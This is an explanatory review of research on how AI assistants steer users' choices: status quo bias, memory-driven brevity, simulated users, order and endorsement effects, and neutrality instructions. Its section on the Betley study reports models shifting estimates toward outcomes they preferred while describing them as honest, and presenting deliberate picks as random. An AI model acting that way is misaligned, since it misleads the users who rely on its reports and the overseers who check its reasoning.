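Seth Wynes and co-authors at the University of Waterloo tested whether a model's advice depends on which option is already in place. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one of their questions, in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

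The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, each with one version that described the policy as new and another that described it as existing. They also varied the cost from 1% to 100%, which produced 4,800 questions, and put these to six chatbots. The chatbots advised going ahead with about 70% of the existing policies and 34% of the new ones. Little of the variation in answers depended on the chatbot.

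The study also reports that the odds of a favourable answer were 7.5 times higher for existing policies, although such answers were only about twice as likely (70% against 34%). Odds compare favourable answers with all others, so 70% corresponds to odds of 2.3 and 34% to odds of 0.5. Those averages give a ratio of about 4.5, and the 7.5 presumably comes from an analysis that also accounts for differences between scenarios.

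Some of this caution may be sensible, because repealing a policy can be disruptive and a policy's existence is weak evidence that somebody had good reasons for it. The result matters for steering because people have the same tendency. In Pilli and Nallur's road safety problem, the budget split already in force gained up to 38 points among human participants. A user who leans towards the current arrangement and asks a chatbot for a second opinion is therefore likely to get an answer that leans the same way. The two effects need not add up, and the Waterloo study did not test whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

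The effect was clearest for policy, and the researchers found no strong sign of it in recipes or home heating. The chatbots suggested electric cars more often to users who already had one, but those users may own a charger, which is a good reason to buy another electric car. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to Norwegians than to Canadians, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them.

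### Saved preferences and shorter answers

An assistant's memory can also change how it presents a choice. *Remembered as Brief* tested this with 20 decisions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children. In one condition, the assistant's notes about the user included the line "Prefers short, simple answers".

With neutral notes, the models almost never named an option without explaining the trade-off. With the added line, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 38% of answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 15%, GLM-5.3 Flash in 10% and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. Each figure comes from 40 answers, so Luna's 3% is a single answer. Gemini's reply to the Edinburgh question recommended the train for its carbon footprint and for being easier with children, and mentioned no advantage of flying.

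A user who asked for short answers while planning a dinner may months later get a verdict on life insurance where someone else would get a comparison. Gemini's median answer across the study's 100 scenarios fell from 482 words to 38, which leaves little room for both sides. But brevity alone doesn't fully explain the missing comparisons, because a short answer can still give both sides, as in "the train is easier with luggage, but flying is faster."

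The saved line affected which facts the answers included as well as how they presented them. Across all the scenarios, the share of answers that left out something critical to the decision rose from 4–16% to 12–64%, depending on the model. The study did not measure asymmetric elaboration, where one option loses more of its advantages or warnings than another. Because the researcher wrote the memory notes and tested the models through APIs, the study shows what such a note can do but not how often deployed assistants save one.

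### What purchase conversations leave out

Records of real conversations contain the assistant's advice but may not show how the user responded to it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which people wanted help with a purchase. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. The user wrote something further about the same purchase in only 18.

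Those 18 users sent 47 more messages, mostly to ask for other options, compare candidates or check prices and cancellation terms. One rejected the suggested hotels as too expensive and too far away. None of them reported buying anything, promised to buy or gave up on the purchase.

Anywhere from none to all of the 67 people could have made a purchase afterwards, because a user who books the first hotel and closes the chat leaves the same record as one who ignores the advice. The logs can show which options an assistant put first and which objections users raised, but users usually make their choice outside the chat.

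The sample is also small and unusual. About three-quarters of the conversations were about accommodation, travel or leisure. All of them came from Aiso, a company Tannenbaum founded that helps brands become more visible in AI answers. A single AI assistant selected and labelled the conversations, and no human checked its work. A larger sample of the same kind would still lack data on the outcome.

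Surveys ask about outcomes directly, but their figures are easy to misread. Tannenbaum cites one from July 2026 in which 57.5% of American AI users said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. This is the share of people who had ever done so, not the share of conversations that led to a purchase. If each conversation has the same chance *q* of leading to one, the share of people with at least one purchase after *m* conversations is

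1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If each conversation has a 35% chance of leading to a purchase, the chance of at least one purchase over two conversations is about 58%. A 5% chance per conversation gives about the same result over 17 conversations. The survey result is therefore consistent with assistants that often lead to purchases and with assistants that rarely do.

Tannenbaum suggests recruiting people when they start looking for a product and asking them later what they bought. This would show what people chose, but some would have chosen the recommended hotel room or phone anyway. To measure the effect of the phrase "my pick", researchers would also have to show a random half of those people the same options without that phrase.

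## Simulated users as a substitute for human participants

Testing presentations on people quickly becomes expensive. Three phone plans can appear in six orders, with one or none marked as "my pick", and each plan's reliability can be given as calls completed or calls dropped. That makes 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 versions of one short answer. Detecting a five-point difference reliably takes about 1,250 people per version, so a full test would need 240,000 participants. A developer can instead have a language model play the user and collect as many choices for little money. Those choices are useful only if simulated users react to presentation as people do.

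### Building a simulated participant

Pilli and Nallur built a simulated double of each person in their chatbot experiment. They gave a model the person's age, sex, country and employment status, followed by the transcript of the conversation up to the choice problem, and asked it to choose. Each double saw the same version of the problem as the real participant, so they could calculate the effect of framing or the status quo in the same way for both.

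The weakest of the three instructions told the model only that it was a participant in a research study, the middle one asked it to answer as naturally as in everyday life, and the strongest told it to be highly susceptible to biases such as framing. The table compares people with GPT-4.1 after simple questions. Its figures are in Cohen's *h*, which reaches its maximum of 3.14 when everyone switches.

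| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, plain instruction | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trapped in a tunnel | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Choice of restaurant | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| Car or public transport | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| Road safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 2.78 |
| Inherited money | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |
| Teaching job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

With the plain instruction, GPT-4.1 reproduced the direction of the human effects, but most of them were much larger. In the job problem, 70% of people chose the more prestigious college when they already worked there, and 53% did when they worked at the other one, a difference of 17 points. Among the simulated people, the difference was about 97 points. Telling the model to be biased brought two of the framing effects closer to the human ones, but it also produced a very large status quo effect for inherited money, where people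 had shown almost none.

One likely cause of the exaggeration is that the model ran at temperature zero, so it always gave its most probable answer. Suppose the model predicts that 45% of people would take Birch after one presentation and 55% after another. If every simulated user gives the likelier answer, the share taking Birch goes from 0% to 100%, and a 10-point effect appears as 100 points.

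### Older models and individual people

Pilli and Nallur also counted how often each model's results matched the human data on whether an effect was statistically significant. Each problem had two tests, one after simple questions and one after demanding questions, for a total of 12. With the plain instruction, GPT-4.1 mini matched the human data in 10 tests, GPT-4.1 in 9, GPT-5 mini in 8 and GPT-5 in only 4. People showed a significant effect in 6 of the 12, so a simulator that always predicted one would have scored 6. When the models were told to be biased, GPT-5 scored 8 and GPT-4.1 only 7, so the ranking also depends on the instruction. A newer model is therefore not necessarily a better substitute for people, and researchers who change the model or the prompt need to check the results against human data again.

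The simulated users were poor at reproducing individual participants' choices. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), which covers the three status quo problems, reports that GPT-4.1 predicted individual choices with a precision of 68.5% at best. Replacing the participants' own replies with random text lowered precision only slightly, so the model seems to have relied on what people generally do in such problems.

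That paper's results on the inherited money are also inconsistent. Its table shows 74% of people choosing the moderate-risk company when they already held it and 22% when they held the high-risk one, which would be a large status quo effect. But the paper reports an effect of 0.09, which makes sense only if the 22% should be 78%. If the table is right, GPT-4.1 missed an effect instead of correctly finding none.

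All six problems come from published experiments, so the models may have learned the results during training. They would have no published result to recall for a developer's new answer about phone plans.

### The right choice for a different reason

When simulated users' choices shift in the same direction as people's, the reasons may still differ. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Before each choice, a sentence presented the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a treat after a small reward, or as a practical matter. All 12 models chose the premium version more often after the pleasure sentences, and the average model chose it more than twice as often.

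Research suggests that people care less about price and more about quality when they think of a purchase as a pleasure. The researchers tested ten of the models for this pattern by varying prices and descriptions. Only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence type showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both. A simulation could therefore correctly predict that calling Cedar "a treat" attracts buyers at $45 a month, but wrongly predict how many would stay if the price rose to $55. The study had no human participants, so "human-like" here means consistent with earlier research.

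### The order of options

Simulated users can be less influenced than people by the order of a long list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* adapted a 2006 experiment in which people explored 48 unfamiliar songs. Each of 13 models simulated 1,440 listeners with different ages, countries and favourite genres, who saw the titles in random order and picked four to examine. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed even a modest preference for early titles, and it was much weaker than that of the people in the original experiment.

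The researchers' explanation is that people can't consider all 48 titles. If so, a simulated test would understate the advantage of first place in a long hotel list, but the error should be smaller for three phone plans that people read in full. The comparison is loose, however, because the people listened to recordings and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the models read the lyrics of different songs and had to pick exactly four.

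In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, many models choosing between two products reacted to order more than people did, and often in the opposite direction. When both products had the same rating and price, 13 of 17 models showed a significant order effect, and 12 of those favoured the product they saw second. The study did not test people on these matched products. The models were also shopping for a user, not imitating one, so the results show the models' own choices more directly than their ability to predict people's choices.

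The timing of the question matters too. People may give more weight to early or late evidence depending on whether a researcher asks for a judgement after each piece or only at the end. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that many models diverged from the human pattern, and that newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors. If this extends from evidence to options, a developer could get a misleading order effect just by asking simulated users for an opinion after each plan instead of one choice at the end.

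### Endorsements and popularity

The shopping experiment also added a line of text below one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a statement that it was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. Across 1,500 choices by 30 people, such a line raised a product's chance of being chosen by 9.9 percentage points. When AI models made the choices instead, the increase was 37 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 30 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 13 for GPT-5 and 8 for o3.

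The endorsement had a larger effect on 8 of the 17 models than on people. When the products' ratings and prices were matched, the effect rose to 53 points for GPT-5 and 48 for o3. People might also have relied more on the endorsement if the products had been otherwise alike.

The simulation did identify the most effective line, Wirecutter's endorsement, which had the largest average effect on the models and also seems to account for much of the effect on people. This is encouraging for a developer choosing which of ten phrases to test with people, but the line names a trusted reviewer, so most people would probably have guessed it first.

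Descriptions of the user could outweigh every other factor. The models chose the endorsed product almost every time when the instructions said that the user highly valued expert recommendations, but the endorsement had almost no effect when they said that the user distrusted experts. The average effect in a simulated population would therefore depend mainly on how many users the developer had given each description.

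In some versions of the song experiment, listeners could see how many earlier listeners had recommended each song. These counts moved the models' recommendations about nine times as far from their independent choices as in the human experiment, measured as the distance between two sets of shares. Part of that distance built up as each listener's recommendations influenced the next, so a single model does not necessarily react nine times as strongly as a person. The simulated listeners also reacted less to position and more to popularity than people did. A developer who used them to compare moving a plan to the top with labelling it "Most popular" could misjudge which has the stronger influence.

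### The wording of a default

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested whether models follow a default in two games for groups of four. In one, each player decides how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a shared pool that overuse can ruin. In the other, each decides how many to contribute to a project that succeeds only if the group gives at least 60. The researchers filled in an amount in advance and measured how much this raised the probability that the model would choose it:

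pull = P(amount | filled in) − P(amount | no default)

They averaged the pull over seven models and several amounts, for four ways of introducing the default.

| Wording | Taking from the pool | Contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, can be changed | 53 points | 41 points |
| Pre-filled, keep it or choose another | 70 points | 43 points |
| Shown by default, select whatever you prefer | 42 points | 15 points |
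| Suggested by the system, choose what you prefer | 70 points | 32 points |

All four wordings leave the choice open, but the one that stressed the player's own preference influenced choices least in both games. Individual models varied far more between wordings. When the amount filled in was 18 tokens, Llama 3.3 70B chose it with 99% probability after the first wording and 0% after the third. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the models, so extreme reactions can occur even when simulated users aren't forced to give their most likely answer.

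In an earlier human experiment with the pool game, people also moved towards the default at first, by about as much as the models or less. But nobody tested these four wordings on people, so it is unknown whether they would respond to the same small changes. The models also followed defaults less when they could choose only 0, 15 or 30, which is closer to choosing among three phone plans. If a developer tests "my pick" against "one option to consider" on simulated users, a large difference may reflect the model's sensitivity to phrasing more than people's.

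### Users who are supposed to have no preference

Many real users have no view on some features of the options, and a developer might try to simulate them by stating this in the prompt. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this often fails in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They described a user as either fond of risk or cautious, then asked the model to make an unrelated choice for that user, such as between a bright orange and a grey phone case. If the user has no colour preference, the share of orange choices can be any number, but it should be the same for both descriptions.

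The researchers counted a choice as unstable if the share changed by more than 15 points between the descriptions. When the instructions stated a colour preference, at most 3.6% of 477 test cases were unstable in any of five models. When the instructions stated that the user had no preference, 37.7% to 76.3% were unstable, depending on the model. The models usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the user had no preference, so a comprehension check would not have revealed the problem.

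If cautious simulated users favour Birch by the same amount under every presentation, that bias cancels out when the developer subtracts one presentation's share from another's. The bias distorts the comparison when its size depends on the presentation. Ren and colleagues showed this with two investment funds whose brochures were vivid or muted in colour. The models were told that the colours were random and that the user had no preference among them. Fondness for risk raised the share choosing the more volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid, but by 69.5 points when it was muted.

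The effect of the colour label therefore differed by 25.5 points between two kinds of user who supposedly didn't care about colour. Three of the five models had large gaps, and the other two had little or none. Telling the models to ignore the colours still left large gaps. Ren and colleagues reduced the unwanted influence by blocking the model's access to the risk description while it compared options, but this also weakened its response to risk where that response was wanted.

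### Screening presentations

A developer cannot estimate a human effect by dividing the simulated one by a fixed number, because the ratio between them varies from problem to problem. In the table for GPT-4.1, the simulated effect with the plain instruction is about twice the human one for the budget problem and nearly ten times for the transport problem. The effects also rank differently by size, with the budget problem having the largest effect on people but only the fourth largest on the model. The inherited money problem had the smallest effect on both, if the reported effect for people is right.

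This is enough for a rough screening. A developer could run the 192 versions of the phone-plan answer through several models, with several descriptions of the user, and pick five versions that shift choices strongly in most of them. Testing those five on people would take 6,250 participants, instead of 240,000 for all 192. The developer should also test five randomly chosen versions that looked harmless, because simulated users may miss effects that people show, as they did with early positions in the song list. That would bring the total to 12,500 participants.

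Using simulated users to test asymmetric elaboration and tone requires even more caution. None of these experiments varied only the length or confidence of a description and compared how models and people reacted, so developers have no evidence of how well simulated users predict either effect. For all five channels, measuring how many percentage points a presentation shifts people's choices requires human participants.

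## Tests of the instruction to present options neutrally

The easiest remedy to try for steering is to ask the model not to do it. A developer can put a neutrality instruction, such as "present these plans without favouring any of them", in the text the model receives before each conversation, or a user can type one into the chat. To test the instruction, researchers have to compare answers given with and without it, keeping everything else the same. Several teams have done this for the effects of the order in which the model receives the options and of the model's own preferences, but they measured only the models' answers, not the choices people made after reading them.

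### What the companies ask for

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, models should balance several aims to help users make their own decisions. They should avoid steering users with an agenda and be objective by default, but they should also work out what the user wants and give critical feedback. These aims can conflict in an answer about phone plans. If Arrow has no coverage at the user's home, useful feedback has to mention it, so the three plans will not be described equally. The rule is therefore closer to independence from the assistant's own preference than to equal treatment.

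Developers and users can override most of the Model Spec, but OpenAI makes a firmer promise about its own products. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment never to use system messages, the instructions that precede a conversation, to compromise objectivity intentionally in products such as ChatGPT. It also describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. As worded, the promise about system messages does not cover a shop that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model. Both promises also concern intentions, so a model that favours whichever plan comes first in its search results would break neither if nobody intended it to do so.

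The rules on political persuasion are stricter. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. An acceptable answer gives him neutral information on the subjects he mentioned and general arguments for Candidate Y, without persuasion tailored to him. The difference between this answer and tailored persuasion is small, because choosing information to suit a person's interests is a kind of emphasis, one that the persuading models in the e-book experiment often used.

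OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list new guidance on teenagers, on false premises and on a model's capabilities and limits, but mention no change to the rules on objectivity.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution that covers how its model Claude should relate to the company and pursue moral values, as Betley, Treutlein and colleagues note in *Value Leakage* (2026). Companies use such documents to shape a model during training. An instruction in the prompt is much easier to test because it is added after training, so a researcher can delete it and ask the same question again.

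### Telling a model to ignore the order

The most thorough test of such an instruction comes from the film-ranking study by Zhang and colleagues, in which a film's average output rank varied by 3.09 places depending on its position in the input. To measure how far someone could exploit this, the researchers took 300 lists of 25 films and picked one film in each that had no recorded rating from the user. They shuffled each list 50 times and noted the best rank the chosen film achieved.

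A film counted as promoted if its average rank over the 50 shuffles was outside the top five but its best rank was in the top five. Shuffling promoted 36 of the 300 films (12.0%). With only one shuffle per list, it promoted 2.3%, which is closer to what an ordinary user would see when nobody is trying to manipulate the ranking.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the instruction at the top of the prompt with five other instructions to disregard order, each written in a different style, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

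| Instruction | Gap between best and worst input position | Films promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no mention of order | 3.09 places | 12.0% |
| Treat the films as an unordered set | 3.12 places | 12.0% |
| Ignore the order, which is random | 3.15 places | 12.3% |
| Act as a ranker that never reacts to order | 2.93 places | 12.7% |
| Judge each film alone, then compare them step by step | 3.20 places | 12.3% |
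| Follow four numbered rules against using order | 3.03 places | 13.0% |

None of the five wordings helped. The numbered rules did slightly worse than the original, but a difference of three films out of 300 is no reason to think they did harm. The experiment would very probably have detected an instruction that halved the number of promoted films from 36 to 18.

Changing the model worked much better. In one version, the researchers trained the model on two orders of the same list and penalised it when a film's score differed between them. This cut the share of promoted films to 0.7%, or two out of 300. Training on shuffled lists without the penalty left the share almost unchanged, at 11.7%. A redesigned model, which gave every film the same position number and restricted how the films could influence one another, cut the share to zero.

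Both successful methods made the rankings somewhat less accurate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the original model scored 0.829, the model with the penalty 0.777 and the redesigned one 0.784. Accuracy fell more on a set of Amazon books, where the original model was also far easier to exploit.

| Books from Amazon | Items promoted | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.0% | 0.618 |
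| Trained with the penalty | 6.7% | 0.552 |
| Redesigned model | 0.0% | 0.510 |

Zhang and colleagues think position matters more for the books because the data are less useful for predicting which ones a user would like, though they stress that they have not shown this to be the cause. This explanation would fit the audits of software tools, in which order influenced choices most when the listings were nearly identical.

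The researchers conclude from the five failed wordings that the bias is "mechanistic", meaning it comes from how the model processes a list and not from a misunderstanding of the task. That may well be right for this model, but the setup made it hard for the instruction to work. The model was a small Llama with about 3 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to rank films, and fine-tuning on a single task can teach a model to largely ignore the wording of the request. The model also ranks films by the probability it assigns to the text of each one, without writing anything, so an instruction to reason step by step could not produce any reasoning.

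An assistant that writes out its reasoning may respond better to such an instruction. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, an instruction to ignore position weakened but did not remove position effects in larger commercial models. Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and found that size made no clear difference to how easily reordering could promote an item, but they tried the five wordings only on the small model.

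In the same study, the models whose rankings changed most under ordinary shuffling were also the easiest to exploit, with a correlation of −0.97 across 24 combinations of model and dataset. A developer who relies on an instruction to present options neutrally could therefore test it easily by shuffling a list a few times, with and without the instruction, and seeing whether the instruction makes the rankings agree more.

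### Saying that the order is random

A prompt can also include a note that the options are in random order. Writers often put the most important item first, so a model trained on their texts may treat first place as a sign of importance. If so, the note should remove the effect of order.

In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) gave a June 2023 version of GPT-4 three words, labelled A, B and C, and asked which of the last two was closer in meaning to the first. They swapped both the order of those two words and their labels. A third of the prompts ended with the sentence "I have randomized the order and labels of these two items", another third included a statement that the researchers had *chosen* the order and labels, and the rest had neither. They asked 64,800 questions in total.

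GPT-4 picked the first option 63.8% of the time when the prompt described the order as random and 65.0% when it described the order as chosen. An unbiased model would have picked it 50% of the time. Even when the prompt described the order as random, GPT-4 picked a word about 28 percentage points more often when it was listed first than when it was listed second.

With Llama 3.1, the same sentences reversed the model's bias, so that it favoured the second option, and made the bias stronger. Both "randomized" and "chosen" had this effect, so the model seems to have reacted to the mention of order and not to how the order was described. A developer who added such a note to a shopping assistant could change which product it favours without making it more neutral.

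When the researchers asked GPT-4 about the problem directly, it answered that its choice would depend only on the items in each set, not on their order or labels. This answer can't replace swapping the options and checking the results.

In an earlier experiment in the paper, GPT-4 compared sets of several items in 32 versions of the prompt and strongly favoured the label B over C. Replacing the letters with symbols such as % and * reduced that preference but raised the share of answers that went to the first option from 53.6% to 73.4%. Asking for an explanation reduced GPT-4's preference for the first option from 67.9% to 58.3%, but increased it in the older GPT-3.

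Asking the question in all 32 versions and taking the majority answer did work. Brucks and Toubia had filled the sets at random, so neither set should have won more often across many comparisons. The majority answer chose one set 50.01% of the time with GPT-4 and 50.06% with Llama 3.1. Random answers would also score about 50%, so they compared the answers with a rough outside measure of similarity as well, and the majority answer was more accurate on that too. Each single answer stays as biased as before, as with any counterbalancing.

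Other researchers found the same with exam-style questions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, as summarised in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), neither a note about randomised options nor a request for step-by-step reasoning eliminated the models' bias. Most of this evidence comes from models that are now several generations old, and newer models generally follow instructions better. The evidence shows that the instruction can fail completely and sometimes increase the bias, but not how often it fails today.

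### A conversation with no assigned stance

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model is not necessarily neutral when nobody has told it to take a side, though developers sometimes treat it as such. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10). Three groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and rated the question again. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough in one group and that it had gone too far in another, and gave it no stance in the third. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views without any AI.

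Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model argued for it, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when the model argued for that. When the model had no assigned stance, people moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" (*p* = 0.011, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 points), nearly two-fifths of the effect of openly arguing for that view. This shift was larger among people who had initially leaned the other way.

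The model in the third group was given no stance, but it was not told to be neutral either. Its instructions gave the topic, asked it to keep the conversation going and limited the length of its replies. They did not ask it to cover both sides or keep its views out of the discussion. The result therefore shows where GPT-4o's conversations led by default. The experiment did not test an instruction to be neutral, which might have removed the shift, left it in place or reversed it.

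The transcripts suggest how such a shift could happen. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the techniques in each conversation, and its labels matched human coding about 92% of the time.

| Technique | No stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced new facts or examples | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Engaged with the person's own reasons | 74% | 85% | 52% |

When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, it also used cautious language in 89% of conversations, compared with 56% to 66% in the other two groups, and changed the subject in 55%, compared with 21% to 27%. The two instructions to take a side mirrored each other, but the model gave more facts for one side and hedged more on the other. The same differences in detail and tone could tilt an answer about phone plans. An assistant that tried to present both positions in one answer might show the same imbalance,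 although nobody in this experiment asked for one.

Some of the imbalance may come from the subject, as Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be harder to find. Because the comparison group spoke alone, the study also can't show whether ten minutes with a fair-minded human would have moved opinions as much. It measured opinions on one contested topic, which is fairly different from choosing a product.

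People were poor judges of how much the conversation had influenced them. They rated the model as about equally persuasive in all three groups, even though its effects differed in size and direction. Flattering people and avoiding disagreement made the model seem more persuasive but had no detectable link with how far opinions moved. The evidence for that last result is weak in the group with no stance, because 98% of its conversations showed such behaviour, which left almost none for comparison.

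### Instructions against the model's own preferences

Betley and colleagues tested whether a model's answers are independent of its own preferences by changing only a detail that should not affect the answer but that the model might have a preference about. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate possible of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. If the estimate is above a certain number, money will go to a good cause, and if it is below, to a bad one. Other versions of the prompt swap the two causes.

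Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. In one example, the money would go to the good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The summary of its reasoning moves from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, and finally 36 million, repeatedly describing the current figure as honest. Qwen models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for the number that would help. Explicitly asking for accuracy did not stop the preference from affecting the answer, and Claude's reasoning would have misled a user who checked it.

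The other tasks come closer to ordinary advice. Claude models gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues found a similar pattern when a user who was considering a duller job at another company asked for research on how much interesting work matters. The company's name changed how strongly the answer stressed that consideration. Such selective emphasis could favour one option in a list, and most of the models never mentioned it.

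Only one of these tasks included an instruction to be fair. The researchers gave coding agents a file of text responses to grade, all written by one model but attributed to several. Every agent gave higher marks to responses attributed to more capable models. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, also preferred responses labelled Claude Opus 3 to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's agent Codex did the reverse in one of the two sets of responses. When the researchers told the agents to grade fairly, the bias disappeared in Claude Code but not in Codex.

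The success with Claude Code is encouraging. A plausible reason this instruction worked where "ignore the order" did not is that a name in a file is separate from the text to be graded, so an agent can ignore it or even delete the column, whereas a model has to read a list in some order. But a developer who can delete the names doesn't need the instruction, and the Codex result shows that the same sentence may do nothing in a rival product.

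The finding on random choices is more troubling for anyone who hopes to make answers neutral by shuffling the options. Betley and colleagues first asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated higher. The bias remained when the models had access to a clock, whose digits they could have used to make a properly random choice. The models mostly presented the pick as random, even when their summarised reasoning indicated a deliberate choice.

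If this carries over to lists, an assistant told to "put the plans in random order" would not shuffle them fairly. Suppose it puts Birch first in 50% of its answers, instead of the 33% expected from a fair shuffle. If first place adds 10 points, as in the invented phone-plan table, Birch's share of choices would rise by about (0.50 − 0.33) × 10 = 1.7 points. This effect is small, but it would favour the same plan across all users, and anyone who read only the instruction would believe the order was balanced. Software outside the model can shuffle the plans without this risk.

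The study is a poor basis for ranking companies. The researchers developed most of the tasks on Claude models, so they were more likely to find biases in Claude than in other models. A model that shows no bias may have no preference between the outcomes, in which case its answer is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had one. Many of the biases were also small.

### Fairness instructions and the wording of a question

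For attribute framing, the nearest evidence comes from research on social stereotypes. A question can ask who is good at something or who is bad at it, and a fair model should be equally fair in both cases. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One set of questions describes two people from different social groups without enough information to answer, so the correct reply is always "unknown". The bias score is zero for an unbiased model and positive for one whose answers follow the stereotype. The researchers define the framing disparity as

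framing disparity = bias with positive wording − bias with negative wording

For questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. The two scores average 7.4, so a test that reported only the average would make the model look much fairer than it was with either wording.

An instruction can improve the average score without reducing the disparity between wordings. If it lowers two wordings' hypothetical scores from 12 and 4 to 6 and −2, the average falls from 8 to 2, but the scores are still 8 points apart. Several real tests had similar results. Lim and colleagues tried existing prompts that told models to treat groups equally, to reason first or to revise their answers. All of them reduced the disparity on the questions with an "unknown" option. On a test of harmful replies to open-ended requests, they lowered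 the overall rate of harm, but the difference between wordings often remained. On yes-or-no decisions about people, some of the prompts made the disparity worse.

Their own method asks the model to answer, rewrite the question with the opposite wording, write a guideline for treating both versions alike and then revise the first answer, which takes four calls to the model instead of one. On the "unknown" questions, it reduced the disparity by 92% on average. It was less effective on the open-ended test. With Llama 3.1 8B, harmful replies fell from 4.7% to 1.7%, but the difference between wordings fell by less than half, from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

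These experiments vary the user's question, not the assistant's answer. They suggest that a user who asks which plan "drops the fewest calls" may get a different recommendation from one who asks which "completes the most", and that a general request for fairness may not prevent this. They don't show whether an assistant with a neutrality instruction would describe Arrow, Birch and Cedar in the same terms. Using the same terms might not be enough, because the lung cancer experiment showed that a frame applied equally to every option can still steer the choice.

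### When a fairness instruction overcorrects

A fairness instruction can also create a difference that barely existed without it. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) asked three small open models to recommend five jobs or news stories to each of 300 users, based on ten earlier items. The neutral prompt referred to "this user". Other versions replaced those words with a pronoun ("her", "him" or "them") or a role that hints at age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen".

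If gender had no effect, the list for "her" would resemble the neutral list as closely as the list for "him" does. The researchers measured the overlap between each list and the neutral one, averaged it for each group, and subtracted the lowest average from the highest. The table shows this gap for job recommendations, in percentage points of overlap. In the three fairness instructions, the researchers told the model it was an unbiased recommender, asked it to reflect on possible biases, or named the particular bias to avoid.

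| Model and attribute | No fairness instruction | Unbiased role | Reflect on biases | Avoid the named bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, gender | 6 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gender | 8 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, gender | 11 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, age | 57 | 37 | 47 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, age | 50 | 34 | 14 | 19 |
| Mistral 7B, age | 35 | 37 | 29 | 29 |

The instructions narrowed the age gaps, which were large to begin with, in eight of nine cases, but widened the gender gaps, which were small, in seven of nine. Gemma's gender gap roughly tripled under each wording. The paper's headline figure, an improvement in fairness of up to 74%, comes from the best combination, the age test on Llama with the request to reflect on biases.

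One possible explanation is that a warning about bias makes the pronoun more noticeable. A model that would have ignored "her" may start adjusting its recommendations once the prompt mentions discrimination. Rotar and colleagues found cases of this in the news task, where a fairness instruction led to lists made up mainly of stories about women. Similarly, an assistant told "do not favour the cheapest plan" might start to disparage that plan.

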